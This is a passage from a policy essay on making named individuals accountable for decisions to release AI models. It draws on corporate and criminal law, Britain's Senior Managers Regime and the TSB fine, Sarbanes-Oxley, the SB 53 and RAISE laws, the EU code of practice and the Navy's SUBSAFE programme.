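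Selling shares to the public creates a different kind of legal risk. Anthropic's filing, as Sharma notes, describes how its Frontier Red Team checks each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. If an important statement like that were false when investors bought the shares, they could sue every director and everyone who signed the filing, without proving that any of them meant to deceive. Individuals have a defence if they made a reasonable investigation. Under the same law, former outside directors of WorldCom, a telecoms company that collapsed after an accounting fraud, agreed in 2005 to pay nearly $25 million of their own money. Directors can therefore be personally liable under securities law for what a company tells investors about its safety checks, even when they would not be liable under Delaware law for approving the release.

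### Criminal liability for having the power to prevent harm

Prosecutors normally have to prove that an executive intended a crime or at least knew the relevant facts. American courts apply a stricter rule, the responsible corporate officer doctrine, under some laws that protect public health. Under this rule, a person can be guilty because they had the authority to prevent a violation and failed to do so, even if they did not know about it.

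The doctrine began with the case of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a company in Buffalo that bought medicines from manufacturers and sold them under its own label. Some of the medicines were mislabelled or too weak. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted him. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four, reasoning that Congress had placed the risk on people "standing in responsible relation to a public danger" rather than on customers who could not protect themselves.

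*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the rule to the head of a much larger organisation. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. Government inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him about it. He consulted the company's head of legal affairs, who told him the manager in charge of Baltimore was dealing with the problem. When inspectors returned, conditions had improved but there were still signs of rodents. Acme pleaded guilty, and the jury convicted Park, who was fined $250.

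The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had done neither. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to do so. Trusting his subordinates did not excuse him, particularly as inspectors had earlier found similar conditions at a Philadelphia warehouse. A director who relied on colleagues in the same way would have a strong defence in a Delaware damages suit.

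Critics object that it is unfair to convict people of a crime they did not know about. Justice Frank Murphy, who dissented in Dotterweich's case, wrote that "guilt is personal" and should not lightly be attributed to someone unaware of wrongdoing. Murphy would be right under Thompson's test unless the executive was to blame for not knowing. Defenders mainly reply that executives choose these jobs and that the crime is usually a misdemeanour with a small penalty. That reply weakened in 2016, when a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two executives of an egg producer whose products had caused a salmonella outbreak. Prosecutors had not shown that either man knew the eggs were contaminated, but both had reason to know that conditions on the farms were bad. One of the judges who upheld the sentences thought the doctrine requires at least negligence.

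The doctrine is easiest to justify when the person had been warned and had the power to act, as Park had. Limiting liability to such people would remove most of the unfairness while preserving most of the incentive to investigate.

When several people in a company each hold a veto, prosecutors could use the doctrine to charge all of them, because each had the power to stop the release. A director who can act only as part of a majority could more plausibly claim to have been powerless. The chief executive and others who can halt a model alone would therefore face the greatest risk of prosecution. Companies might be tempted to move that power to committees, so that no individual has it.

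For now this is mostly hypothetical, because the doctrine depends on the statute violated, and no federal statute applies it to frontier AI models as such. SB 53 provides for civil penalties, not prison. Executives could be prosecuted if a model came under an existing law such as the one used against Park, for instance because their company marketed it as a medical device. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that Bowen Wan's parents accuse ChatGPT of effectively practising medicine without a licence, but the case is a private lawsuit, not a prosecution.

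### What the White House accord requires

The federal government has so far relied on companies' promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. In early December the companies agreed to deadlines. By December 31, each must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Standards for internal controls and reviews by boards are to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

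These duties fall on companies, not individuals. Faisal notes that a company faces no penalty under the accord for missing a date, and an executive who ignored an auditor would not break any law merely by breaking the accord.

The audits could still affect what directors owe under Delaware law. If an auditor tells a board that staff are leaving out safeguards, directors who do nothing will find it hard to claim they weren't warned. A favourable audit would help their defence, since directors can rely on an expert the company chose with reasonable care. Each company hires its own auditor, so shareholders who sue after a bad release may have to argue about whether it chose carefully.

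## Making one named person responsible

American law mostly determines who should have prevented a harm only after it occurs. A company or regulator can settle part of that question beforehand by appointing a decision owner, the one named person who must answer for a given decision, even if others can advise on it or veto it. Managers have long believed that this makes people try harder, though the reason is not obvious, since being named gives a person no more skill, information or authority.

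### Why a fair-minded superior may punish nobody

*Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2025) explains the belief with a mathematical model. A superior gives a team a task that needs work from at least two members, and promises each member a bonus. The members get a chance, in random order, to take charge by doing their own part and asking the others to do theirs. Anyone who takes charge can count on help, because members dislike letting down a committed colleague. The members can see what each of them does, but the superior sees only whether the team succeeded.

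A ruthless superior could withhold every bonus after a failure. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that this kind of collective punishment can stop team members from leaving the work to each other. But the superior in the model dislikes punishing anyone who was not really responsible, and at most one person ever is. A member who passes up the chance to take charge does no damage while somebody else can still step forward, so only the last member to pass causes the task to fail.

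The superior does not know who was last. Let *b* be a member's bonus, *κ* the cost to the superior of punishing an innocent person, and *p* the probability that a particular member was responsible. Withholding the bonus saves *b* but has an expected cost of *κ*(1 − *p*), so the superior withholds it only if *p* is greater than 1 − *b*/*κ*. Suppose a team has five members with bonuses of $10,000 each, and the superior would give up $30,000 to avoid punishing an innocent person. The superior has to be more than two-thirds sure that a member was responsible before withholding that member's bonus. Since each of the five is equally likely to have been last, the probability is at most one-fifth and nobody loses a bonus. The members foresee this, so none takes charge.

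Li and Schnedler prove that this happens whenever *κ* is more than twice the largest bonus. Even in a team of two, the superior would have to be more than 50% sure that a particular member was guilty, and can never be that sure.

Naming one person solves the problem when that person is the only one who can lose a bonus. The others get paid whatever happens, so nobody expects them to take charge, though they will still help when asked. If the task fails, the superior knows that the named person did not organise it and can withhold the bonus with a clear conscience. The named person knows this and therefore takes charge. But if the superior can also punish the others, naming someone achieves nothing, because any of them might have been the last to pass up the chance to take charge.

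The result depends on some strong assumptions. The named person must be able to get colleagues to help. If nobody on the team can do this, the task fails whoever is named, and if exactly one member can, that member is responsible even without being named. The model also leaves out luck. If a careful team can still fail, the superior has to accept sometimes punishing a named person who did nothing wrong. Finally, the model assumes the superior cannot find out who did what, whereas a company can read its own emails and logs.

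Immunity for everyone else is the hardest condition to accept. In the hospital example, the engineering manager who left out two filters would keep the bonus, and only the head of product would suffer. In the model, the other members work hard out of loyalty to the colleague in charge, which is a poor motive for a reviewer whose job is to stop that colleague. A more acceptable arrangement would give each possible failure one owner and protect the others only from blame for that failure. The safety group would answer for its tests, and somebody else would answer for confirming that all four filters were in place. This arrangement goes beyond what Li and Schnedler prove, but Britain regulates its bankers in roughly this way.

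### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) concluded that top bankers had escaped accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making", as directors do when they say that nobody told them or that their own vote made no difference. UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good* criticised an "accountability firewall" that sheltered senior figures.

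The Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in March 2016, was the response. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of banks, runs it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities listing what that person answers for. The firm also keeps a responsibilities map, which shows how the statements fit together and should reveal any area without an owner.

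A manager is at fault when something goes wrong in their area only if they did not take the steps that a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take. The commission wanted managers to have to prove that they had taken such steps. CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013) objected that it was unfair both to criminalise individual conduct and to reverse the burden of proof, because boards usually take key decisions collectively. The point about boards is weak, because the commission thought bankers were hiding behind collective decisions. But Parliament dropped the reversal before it took effect, and the regulator now has to prove that a manager's steps fell short.

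This "reasonable steps" test is close to Thompson's standard for negligent ignorance. It demands more of managers than Delaware's bad-faith standard does.

### The fine for TSB's computer failure

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer system over a weekend in April 2018. The data transferred safely, but online, telephone and branch services broke down at once. The problems affected all 550 branches, and some lasted for months. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) explains why the regulator fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled early. According to Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action*, this was the first penalty for breaking the conduct rules written specifically for senior managers.

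The case against Abarca was narrow and concerned his supervision of SABIS, which was one of his listed responsibilities. SABIS, an IT business owned by TSB's Spanish parent, Sabadell, was building the new system and would run it with the help of 85 subcontractors. On April 5, SABIS sent him a letter expressing confidence that the system was ready. Some of its assurances described what suppliers expected to do, not what they had done, and the suppliers had attached caveats. Abarca told the board in a single paragraph that he was satisfied the letter could be relied on. He had not checked whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers, and the board's papers did not include the letter. He also had not made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after several services that moved early had problems.

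Abarca was probably the right person for the regulator to hold responsible. He had known for almost two years what he would have to answer for. He also had real power over the migration, as he chaired the committee that oversaw its delivery and had been instrumental in postponing it from November 2017. He had previously been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish arm, so he was unusually well placed to know its weaknesses, but this should also have made TSB wary of relying on his opinion of it.

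But many other people took part in the decision. Abarca shared responsibility for the outsourcing rules with another senior manager, and the responsibilities map made every member of the executive committee "ultimately accountable" for their own department's part in the migration. In October 2017, the chief risk officer warned the board in a report that TSB still could not understand its full exposure to SABIS. In January 2018, the risk department told the executives that migrating in April would depart from three of the principles they had adopted to make the move safe. In April, the board received a 972-page memo recommending that the bank go ahead. It contained a signed attestation from each executive, all identical except for an extra paragraph about SABIS in Abarca's.

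TSB commissioned the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate. According to The Independent, its report faulted the head of IT for failing to alert management to problems and the board for not challenging the executives more. Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration, report finds* quotes the conclusion that the board had left out "certain additional common sense challenges". Paul Pester, the chief executive, who had stepped down after the failure, blamed Sabadell and SABIS. *TSB board lacked common sense before IT meltdown* reports his claim that SABIS had tested only one of the two new data centres and that the board never knew.

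According to the Bank of England, the two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. That is about 600 times what Abarca paid, and he is the only individual they are known to have fined over the migration. He was the right person to answer for the unchecked letter, but it was also convenient to let him represent the whole failure. Supervising SABIS was one of his listed responsibilities, which made his breach fairly easy to prove. Asking common-sense questions was everyone's job, so it would have been much harder to prove that any one director had failed to ask them. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested even the case against him.

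An AI company could expect the same pattern. If one manager were responsible for confirming that all four filters were in place, a regulator could easily find out whether that manager had done it. It would still be hard to single out any of the committee members who never asked about the filters, unless someone had been assigned to ask.

### Few penalties and lighter rules

British regulators have punished very few senior managers. By October 2020 they had opened 34 investigations involving a senior manager, according to the FCA's *Freedom of Information* (2020) response. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* later reported 68 investigations since 2017, of which about half had closed and two had led to final notices. Mondaq's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality* counted 24 closed investigations, 20 of which ended without formal action.

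UK regulators issued their first fine under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) in 2018, when Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, paid about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. A freedom of information request cited in GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* found no other case in the regime's first seven years. JD Supra's *Former chief executive of bank fined* describes a later fine of £118,808 on the former head of Wyelands Bank as only the third successful action against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, and the second for failing to take reasonable steps.

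These numbers are hard to interpret. In Li and Schnedler's model, the superior never has to carry out a credible threat, because the named person does the job. A regime would therefore produce few fines if it worked perfectly, but also if nobody feared it. The number of investigations suggests that regulators often suspected something had gone wrong. Some of the managers they cleared had presumably taken reasonable steps, and in other cases the regulators may have been unable to prove otherwise.

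Britain is now making the regime lighter. A first set of changes, including to statements of responsibilities and maps, mostly took effect in April 2026, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026). HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out further plans, which need legislation. The government wants to move the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from statute to the regulators' rulebooks, and to let firms just notify the regulators of some appointments that now need advance approval. Some people it consulted warned that having too few named roles could leave gaps or overload whoever held the remaining ones.

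The largest cut is to the rule that employers must certify every year that staff below the senior managers are fit for their jobs. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that proposals published in October would end this requirement and save firms an estimated £229.9 million a year, 53% of what the whole regime costs them. The FCA accepts that it would have less information and fewer ways to prevent trouble. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* have a similar worry about replacing approval with notification.

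Senior managers would keep their personal duties under these proposals. After ten years of experience, the British government has concluded that certifying well over a hundred thousand people is not worth the cost, but it would still name the few at the top. A frontier AI company would need only a handful of decision owners, so it would avoid most of that cost.

### Whether personal accountability changes behaviour

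The Bank of England said in 2020 that the regime was working, as Jones reported for Reuters. In the PRA's evaluation that year, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the firms were telling the regulator what they thought of its rules.

Australia introduced a similar scheme, the Banking Executive Accountability Regime, for its four largest banks in July 2018 and for smaller ones a year later. A broader Financial Accountability Regime replaced it for banks in 2024. Both require firms to hold back part of executives' bonuses for years and to reduce them if the executives fail in their duties. In *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (2023), Elizabeth Sheedy and Dominic Canestrari-Soh drew on interviews with people in the industry, who described clearer roles and more diligent executives.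 Such interviews can show that executives took the regime seriously, but not whether banks lost less money or mistreated fewer customers. Australian law also departs from Li and Schnedler's advice, because two executives who hold the same responsibility are jointly accountable for it.

Better evidence that personal liability matters comes from *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), in which Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when bankers could owe money personally if their bank failed. New marital property laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change, so bankers who had married earlier had more to lose. Banks whose managers married after the change had more debt relative to their capital, were more likely to keep bad loans alive, and lost more capital and deposits in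 the depression of the 1870s. The difference was largest where the wife had brought a lot of property to the marriage.

The comparison is convincing because a banker is unlikely to have chosen his wedding date based on how much risk he planned to take years later. But those bankers risked losing much of their family's wealth. A senior manager who thinks even a fine of £81,620 is unlikely has far less reason to change.

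The best-known American attempt to hold executives personally responsible is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company must certify, for each annual and quarterly report, that to their knowledge it contains no important falsehood and that they have set up controls to make sure important information reaches them. The second statement matters more for the problem of many hands, because an executive who has signed it cannot easily claim that staff had no way to pass on bad news. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the act was wilful.

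In June 2002, shortly before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the top two executives of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem, 2007) found that share prices barely responded. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Beverly Hirtle, 2006) found gains for about 40 bank holding companies. Certification may matter more at a bank because outsiders find it hard to judge what the bank's loans are worth. The same might be true of an AI company's safety tests. But both studies measured what investors believed about the accounts, not whether executives had become more honest.

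Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys examined companies' accounts in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008). Until 2002, companies increasingly used accounting estimates to make their profits look better. Afterwards they did so less, but turned to methods that an auditor is less likely to question, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The certificates can't explain all of this change, because the Act also changed auditing and boards, and the scandals had frightened companies. An AI company should still expect a similar shift. If an executive has to certify the tests on released models, risky work may move to internal models that the certificate does not cover.

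Prosecutors charged Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, with a fraud of about $2.7 billion, including certifying false accounts. All five of the company's former chief financial officers pleaded guilty. Scrushy argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 the jury acquitted him. Because he had certified the accounts, it was easy to decide whom to prosecute, but the prosecutors still had to prove what he knew.

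### What AI companies have to do

No law requires an AI executive to sign for the safety of a model in this way. California came close with SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to designate senior personnel to make sure staff followed the company's safety protocol. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance.

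SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less demanding. A large developer must describe its "internal governance practices" in its published framework, but it does not have to name anyone. The law does require a channel through which staff can report serious dangers anonymously. The company must share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it need not share a report with any officer or director accused in it. This could do as much for accountability as a signature, because a director who has received a report about unmonitored tests can no longer claim not to have been told about them.

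New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill required each developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The governor signed it in December on condition of amendments that replaced much of the text with wording close to California's. The amendments appear to have removed the duty to designate someone. The amended law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

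The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to the British approach. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter separates four jobs. A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages systemic risks, meaning severe risks from the most capable models. Executives who run the activities that create those risks, such as research and product development, are responsible for managing the risks and delegate parts of this work to operational managers. At least one executive who must not run those activities supports and monitors the work. Internal or external auditors check that the company's risk management works. Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs.

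Making the executive who runs research responsible for the risk is sensible, because the safety officer a company might prefer to choose can seldom change what the researchers build. The code is weaker on identifying a single responsible person, because it lets several executives share responsibility for the same risk and doesn't require the company to name them publicly.

| Rule | Who is responsible | What that person risks |
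|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime (UK banks) | A named manager for each area | A fine or a ban |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US listed companies) | Chief executive and chief financial officer, who both sign | Prison for a knowingly false certificate |
| EU code of practice (AI) | A board committee, executives and auditors, each with a different job | Nothing under the code; the EU can fine the company |
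| SB 53 (AI, California) | Nobody in particular | Nothing; the state can seek penalties from the company |
| RAISE Act (AI, New York, from 2027) | Apparently nobody in particular, after amendment | Nothing; the state can seek penalties from the company |

Some AI companies have given individuals responsibility for managing risks, or said they would. Elon Musk's xAI said in its August 2025 risk management framework that it intended to designate "risk owners", for example one for cyberattacks and another for loss of control over AI. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to run its work on severe risks. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a post it gave in October 2024 to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was already its chief science officer. His seniority made him likely to be heard, but he was also overseeing risks that his own research helped to create. The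 EU code tries to avoid having risks monitored by an executive whose work helps create them.

Unlike with a British senior manager's role, the company writes the job description for these roles, can rewrite it, and decides whether the holder has failed. An outsider can ask the named person for an explanation but has no right to one.

### Scapegoats, caution and power

The named person could become a scapegoat. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, delegating shifted most of the punishment to the delegate. A chief executive could exploit this by naming a junior safety manager. The immunity in Li and Schnedler's model would make this worse by protecting everyone more powerful than the manager.

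Two features of the British regime reduce this danger. The firm allocates responsibility before anyone knows what will go wrong, so it can't pick whoever is least popular after a disaster. The named person can also escape blame by showing that they acted reasonably. Neither feature protects a manager whose superiors are equally at fault but have vaguer job descriptions, as the TSB case shows. The chief executive and the chair of the board therefore need specific listed responsibilities too, such as making sure that someone has tested a supplier's assurances.

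A second worry is that people who can be punished for a bad decision will avoid making any. Jones reports that bankers feared a regime of "heads on sticks" that would make senior staff hard to recruit. Li and Schnedler's result partly supports that fear, since the named person shares the credit for a success with everyone essential to it but takes the blame for a failure alone. There is some evidence of excessive caution after Sarbanes-Oxley. *Sarbanes-Oxley and corporate risk-taking* (2010), by Leonce Bargeron, Kenneth Lehn and Chad Zutter, found that several measures of risk-taking fell at American companies compared with foreign ones, but it could not separate the effect of the certificates from that of the Act's other provisions, including its rules on internal controls and independent directors. By contrast, Koudijs and colleagues' study of New England banks found no evidence that limiting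 bankers' liability increased investment in the surrounding counties, so the more cautious bankers do not seem to have held back the local economy.

For a frontier AI company, more caution before a release is largely what the public wants. It becomes a problem when delay is dangerous, as with an urgent security fix. The company can address this by making the same person answer for both unreasonable delay and unreasonable haste. Caution can also take the form of paperwork. TSB's executives produced 972 pages and consultants wrote more than 40 reports, yet a crucial letter never reached the board. A decision owner who fears punishment has a strong reason to add pages, so it would be better to judge them on whether they checked the few things that mattered.

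Naming someone who lacks power would also be pointless. Even the strict responsible corporate officer doctrine spares an executive who was powerless to prevent the violation. Before accepting such a job at an AI company, a sensible person would ask whether they could delay a launch on their own authority, whether they could see the raw test results, and who could dismiss them. If the answers were discouraging, the company should name someone higher up.

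The threat works partly because people fear losing money, so it matters who pays. British regulators forbid a firm to pay a fine they impose on one of its managers. An American AI company can usually cover what its executives owe, which would leave a decision owner with little at stake beyond their job and reputation. Those may be enough, since Hamilton thought censure mattered more than punishment, and a researcher or executive in a small field depends heavily on what colleagues think of them.

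One person can be responsible for explaining a decision without having the sole right to make it. Naming that person therefore does not have to mean giving them sole control, which boards and trusts exist to prevent. In Li and Schnedler's model, naming someone transfers no decision rights. At TSB, Abarca answered for the supplier, but a committee of the board had to approve the migration before it could start. A decision owner needs the power to stop or delay the work and to put unwelcome facts in front of the board. That power does not let anyone launch a dangerous model alone. The risk of concentrated authority arises mainly when the chief executive is the decision owner for everything, because the chief executive can also influence the careers of most of the people who might object.

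## Keeping one decision owner when several bodies hold vetoes

A company that names one decision owner but gives other bodies a veto has to decide whether those bodies are also accountable for failures. In Li and Schnedler's model, naming one person works only if the superior cannot punish anyone else for the failure. But a safety group or board committee that is never held accountable may stop checking, and its veto then offers no protection. If the company holds everyone responsible for the whole decision, the problem of many hands returns.

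A possible solution is to make the decision owner and the veto holders answer for different things. The decision owner answers for the outcome, so if a release or a delay does harm, the owner must explain it to the board no matter who else approved it. Each veto holder answers for the quality of its check and for its decision to consent or refuse. In the hospital example, the safety group would have to justify its tests and its advice, but not the launch date. The committee would have to show what evidence it had when it let the release pass.

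The decision owner would have to explain every failure but should face a penalty only for failing to take reasonable steps, as under Britain's Senior Managers Regime. The same standard should apply to reviewers.

The case for this division of duties is an inference that nobody has tested in an AI company. Li and Schnedler's proof does not cover such a division, because their model has one task and no vetoes. The best support comes from the monitoring experiments, in which people who expected feedback on their own work tried about as hard as people working alone. People would probably still share guilt, but a colleague's consent would no longer excuse a reviewer who skipped a check.

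### How the US Navy certifies a submarine

The US Navy has worked in roughly this way since the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the northeastern coast of the United States on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that the exact cause is unknown, but that a pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

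The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard inspected 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique, on condition that the inspection did not delay the vessel. It found that 14% were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all. The Thresher went to sea anyway. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson adds that records of the work were incomplete or missing, so investigators could not easily find out who had done what.

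Within two months, the Navy set up a submarine safety programme called SUBSAFE to keep water out of the submarine and to ensure it can recover if water gets in. The programme divides authority among three groups. A programme manager is responsible for a submarine's cost, schedule and compliance with the rules, but can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has accepted. The technical authority consists of engineers with formal warrants for particular subjects. They set the requirements and must identify the risk if they allow an exception. A safety and quality office audits everyone's work and can challenge the other two groups.

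When a submarine is ready for sea trials, the program manager presents the evidence to one senior officer and attests that the submarine is safe. The technical authority and the safety office must both attend and agree. According to Sullivan, any of them can stop the process until the others have resolved a problem to their satisfaction. Before approving, the senior officer must verify that everyone concurs, and discuss and resolve any dissent. A team from NASA (2002) that studied the program reported that this officer has ultimate responsibility for certifying a new submarine. The Navy therefore combines shared vetoes with a single decision owner, who remains responsible for the decision even after the others have signed.

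The signatures must also rest on evidence. Workers sign for the jobs they do, and the Navy accepts only facts that someone can verify, such as a weld record or a test result. It will not certify a submarine without that evidence, however good the work was. *Engineering a Safer World* notes that the programme does not use estimates of accident probability, because usually nobody can verify them. At Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, NASA's team found that managers did not punish honest mistakes but could discipline a worker for failing to report one, which makes it safer to sign truthfully.

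The technical authority makes the final decision on technical requirements, so engineers do not have to bargain over the strength of a joint with a manager who is behind schedule. For new submarines, the program manager and the safety office report to different superiors, which supports this arrangement. This separation was weaker for submarines already in service, whose program managers reported to the same deputy commander as the safety office in 2002, although NASA's team thought the office kept its independence.

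NASA (2003) reported that Naval Reactors, the Navy organisation that runs submarines' nuclear reactors, has no separate safety office because it makes every engineer responsible for safety. Critical decisions need the agreement of the program manager and every technical manager concerned. If nobody disagrees, managers must look for differing opinions. This rule is a sensible way to counter the wish for consensus that Feess and colleagues found among the voters they studied.

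### What SUBSAFE has achieved

The Navy has never lost a submarine certified under SUBSAFE. Between 1915 and 1963, it lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years, according to Sullivan. It has lost one since then, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Scorpion had no SUBSAFE certificate because the Navy had postponed the required inspections to shorten an overhaul. But the most likely cause was an exploding torpedo, which the programme does not cover, so the loss is poor evidence for or against SUBSAFE.

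The average of one loss every three years exaggerates the improvement. Leveson's list of losses up to 1963 is one shorter than Sullivan's count, and only three of the losses on it came after 1945, or about one every six years. Even at that lower rate, the Navy would have lost six or seven submarines in the 40 years before Sullivan testified, but it lost one. The programme very probably helped. It is much harder to tell how much the shared vetoes contributed, because the Navy also introduced better valves, air systems and welding. The survival of the San Francisco, which hit an underwater mountain head-on in 2005, is mainly evidence of good engineering. One crew member died, but the hull stayed watertight and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

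The vetoes did not stop people from becoming careless. In the mid-1980s, a senior review group found that past success had made staff complacent and that they were treating standards as goals. Until 1986 the Navy had audited individual submarines but not the organisations responsible for them. It then began auditing all of those organisations, including headquarters, every two years. Staff from the shipyards and other facilities make up about 80% of a typical audit team, so people who work under the rules also check whether others follow them.

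Leveson thinks most of the programme's methods could work in private industry, and contractors already employ many of the 40,000 people involved. But some of its advantages would be hard to reproduce at an AI company. Engineers know what a sound joint is and can test for it, but nobody has an equally clear standard for a safe model, and it is easier to show by testing that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. An AI company that accepted only verifiable facts could certify that all four filters were in place, but not that four were enough. Checking that they were in place would still have caught the mistake in the hospital example.

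The incentives differ too. The Navy is the customer and can refuse a submarine that lacks a certificate, whereas an AI company largely certifies its own product and loses sales while it waits. A submarine takes about five years to build, so a few weeks of review add relatively little to the schedule. Many of the submarine's designers and senior managers also go along on the sea trials, while executives who release a model usually expose strangers to most of the danger.

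SUBSAFE is also narrow. It leaves fires, weapons and reactors to other programmes, which makes its strict rules practical. An AI company that wanted the same rigour would have to choose one or two dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, and accept looser rules for the rest.

### Keeping a record of who objected

A certificate shows who finally agreed, but not who objected or what changed as a result. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies keep a decision record, written before a decision takes effect. It would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Someone would add the outcome later. The decision's owner must be an individual, not a committee or a job title. The record would also name anyone who overrode a warning.

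The record also has to cover decisions made before a release, because they can make the release almost inevitable. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention decisions about which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. A record of OpenAI's decision to restart its hacking evaluations on July 7, 2026, for example, would have shown who approved the restart and whether anyone had told that person about the message board.

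An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary showing who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what followed. The summary would leave out the challengers' names, so a junior researcher could object without becoming publicly known for it. Only the supervisor would see sensitive details, such as a weakness in the model. For example, OpenAI's safety committee has formally asked for a delay twice, and a summary could list what the company changed each time without explaining how to misuse the model.

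If a release did serious harm, reviewers would judge how the owner made the decision. They would ask whether the owner had disclosed the evidence, stated what was uncertain, answered warnings in writing and avoided retaliating against critics. Judging owners only by results would encourage bad habits. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare an executive judged this way to a surgeon who keeps their death rate low by refusing the sickest patients.

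The proposal has weak points. Staff could add objections after a decision, so the record would show dissent that never had a chance to change it, though time-stamps would help with this. Companies could also stage trivial objections. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard the number of decisions that changed after a challenge as the most informative figure a company could publish, but companies could easily inflate it, so the supervisor would have to read some of the records behind it. Lawyers may be the biggest obstacle, because a plaintiff would want to find written warnings that an executive overrode.

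No study shows that such records prevent harm at AI companies. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption. The main reason to keep the record is that it would document in advance, with little effort, what investigators have struggled to establish afterwards.

### Who answers for the approval chain itself

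A record of each decision would not reveal a duty that nobody in the approval chain had been assigned. In the hospital example, nobody had to confirm that all four filters were in place, so the release could have gone wrong even if everyone had kept perfect records.

Thompson thinks that many disasters come from structural faults like this in organisations, and that people who knew about such a fault and had the power to fix it are responsible for leaving it alone. But looking for the designer of a bad structure often leads back to the problem of many hands, because many people shaped it over the years and some have left. There may have been nobody who both noticed the fault and had the power to fix it.

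Thompson therefore wants organisations to assign this responsibility for the future by appointing overseers to monitor the structure and change it, or recommend changes, before it fails. If it then fails because the overseers neglected a known weakness, everyone will know whom to blame. He admits the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more hands, but the overseers would have "more precisely defined responsibilities".

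The overseers need to be independent and knowledgeable, so that they can't plead pressure or ignorance, the two excuses he allows individuals. These requirements conflict, because people learn how an organisation really works by spending years inside it and making friends there, and those friendships make it harder to be independent. Paul Christiano, who was appointed to OpenAI's safety committee, has knowledge from his years at the company that few outsiders have, but those years may also have given him loyalties.

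An organization that appoints overseers still needs to find out what individuals did. Thompson criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, for declining to blame individuals. One of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. The commission instead diagnosed general faults such as a "failure of imagination", which gave reformers little help in deciding whose job to change. For example, the counterterrorism adviser Richard Clarke had regular access to the president and his senior officials under Bill Clinton but less under George W. Bush. If warnings did not get through, the national security adviser might have neglected them, or Clarke's office might have been in the wrong place within the government. The first fault calls for a different person and the second for a different structure, and an inquiry that avoids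 naming individuals cannot determine which fault occurred.

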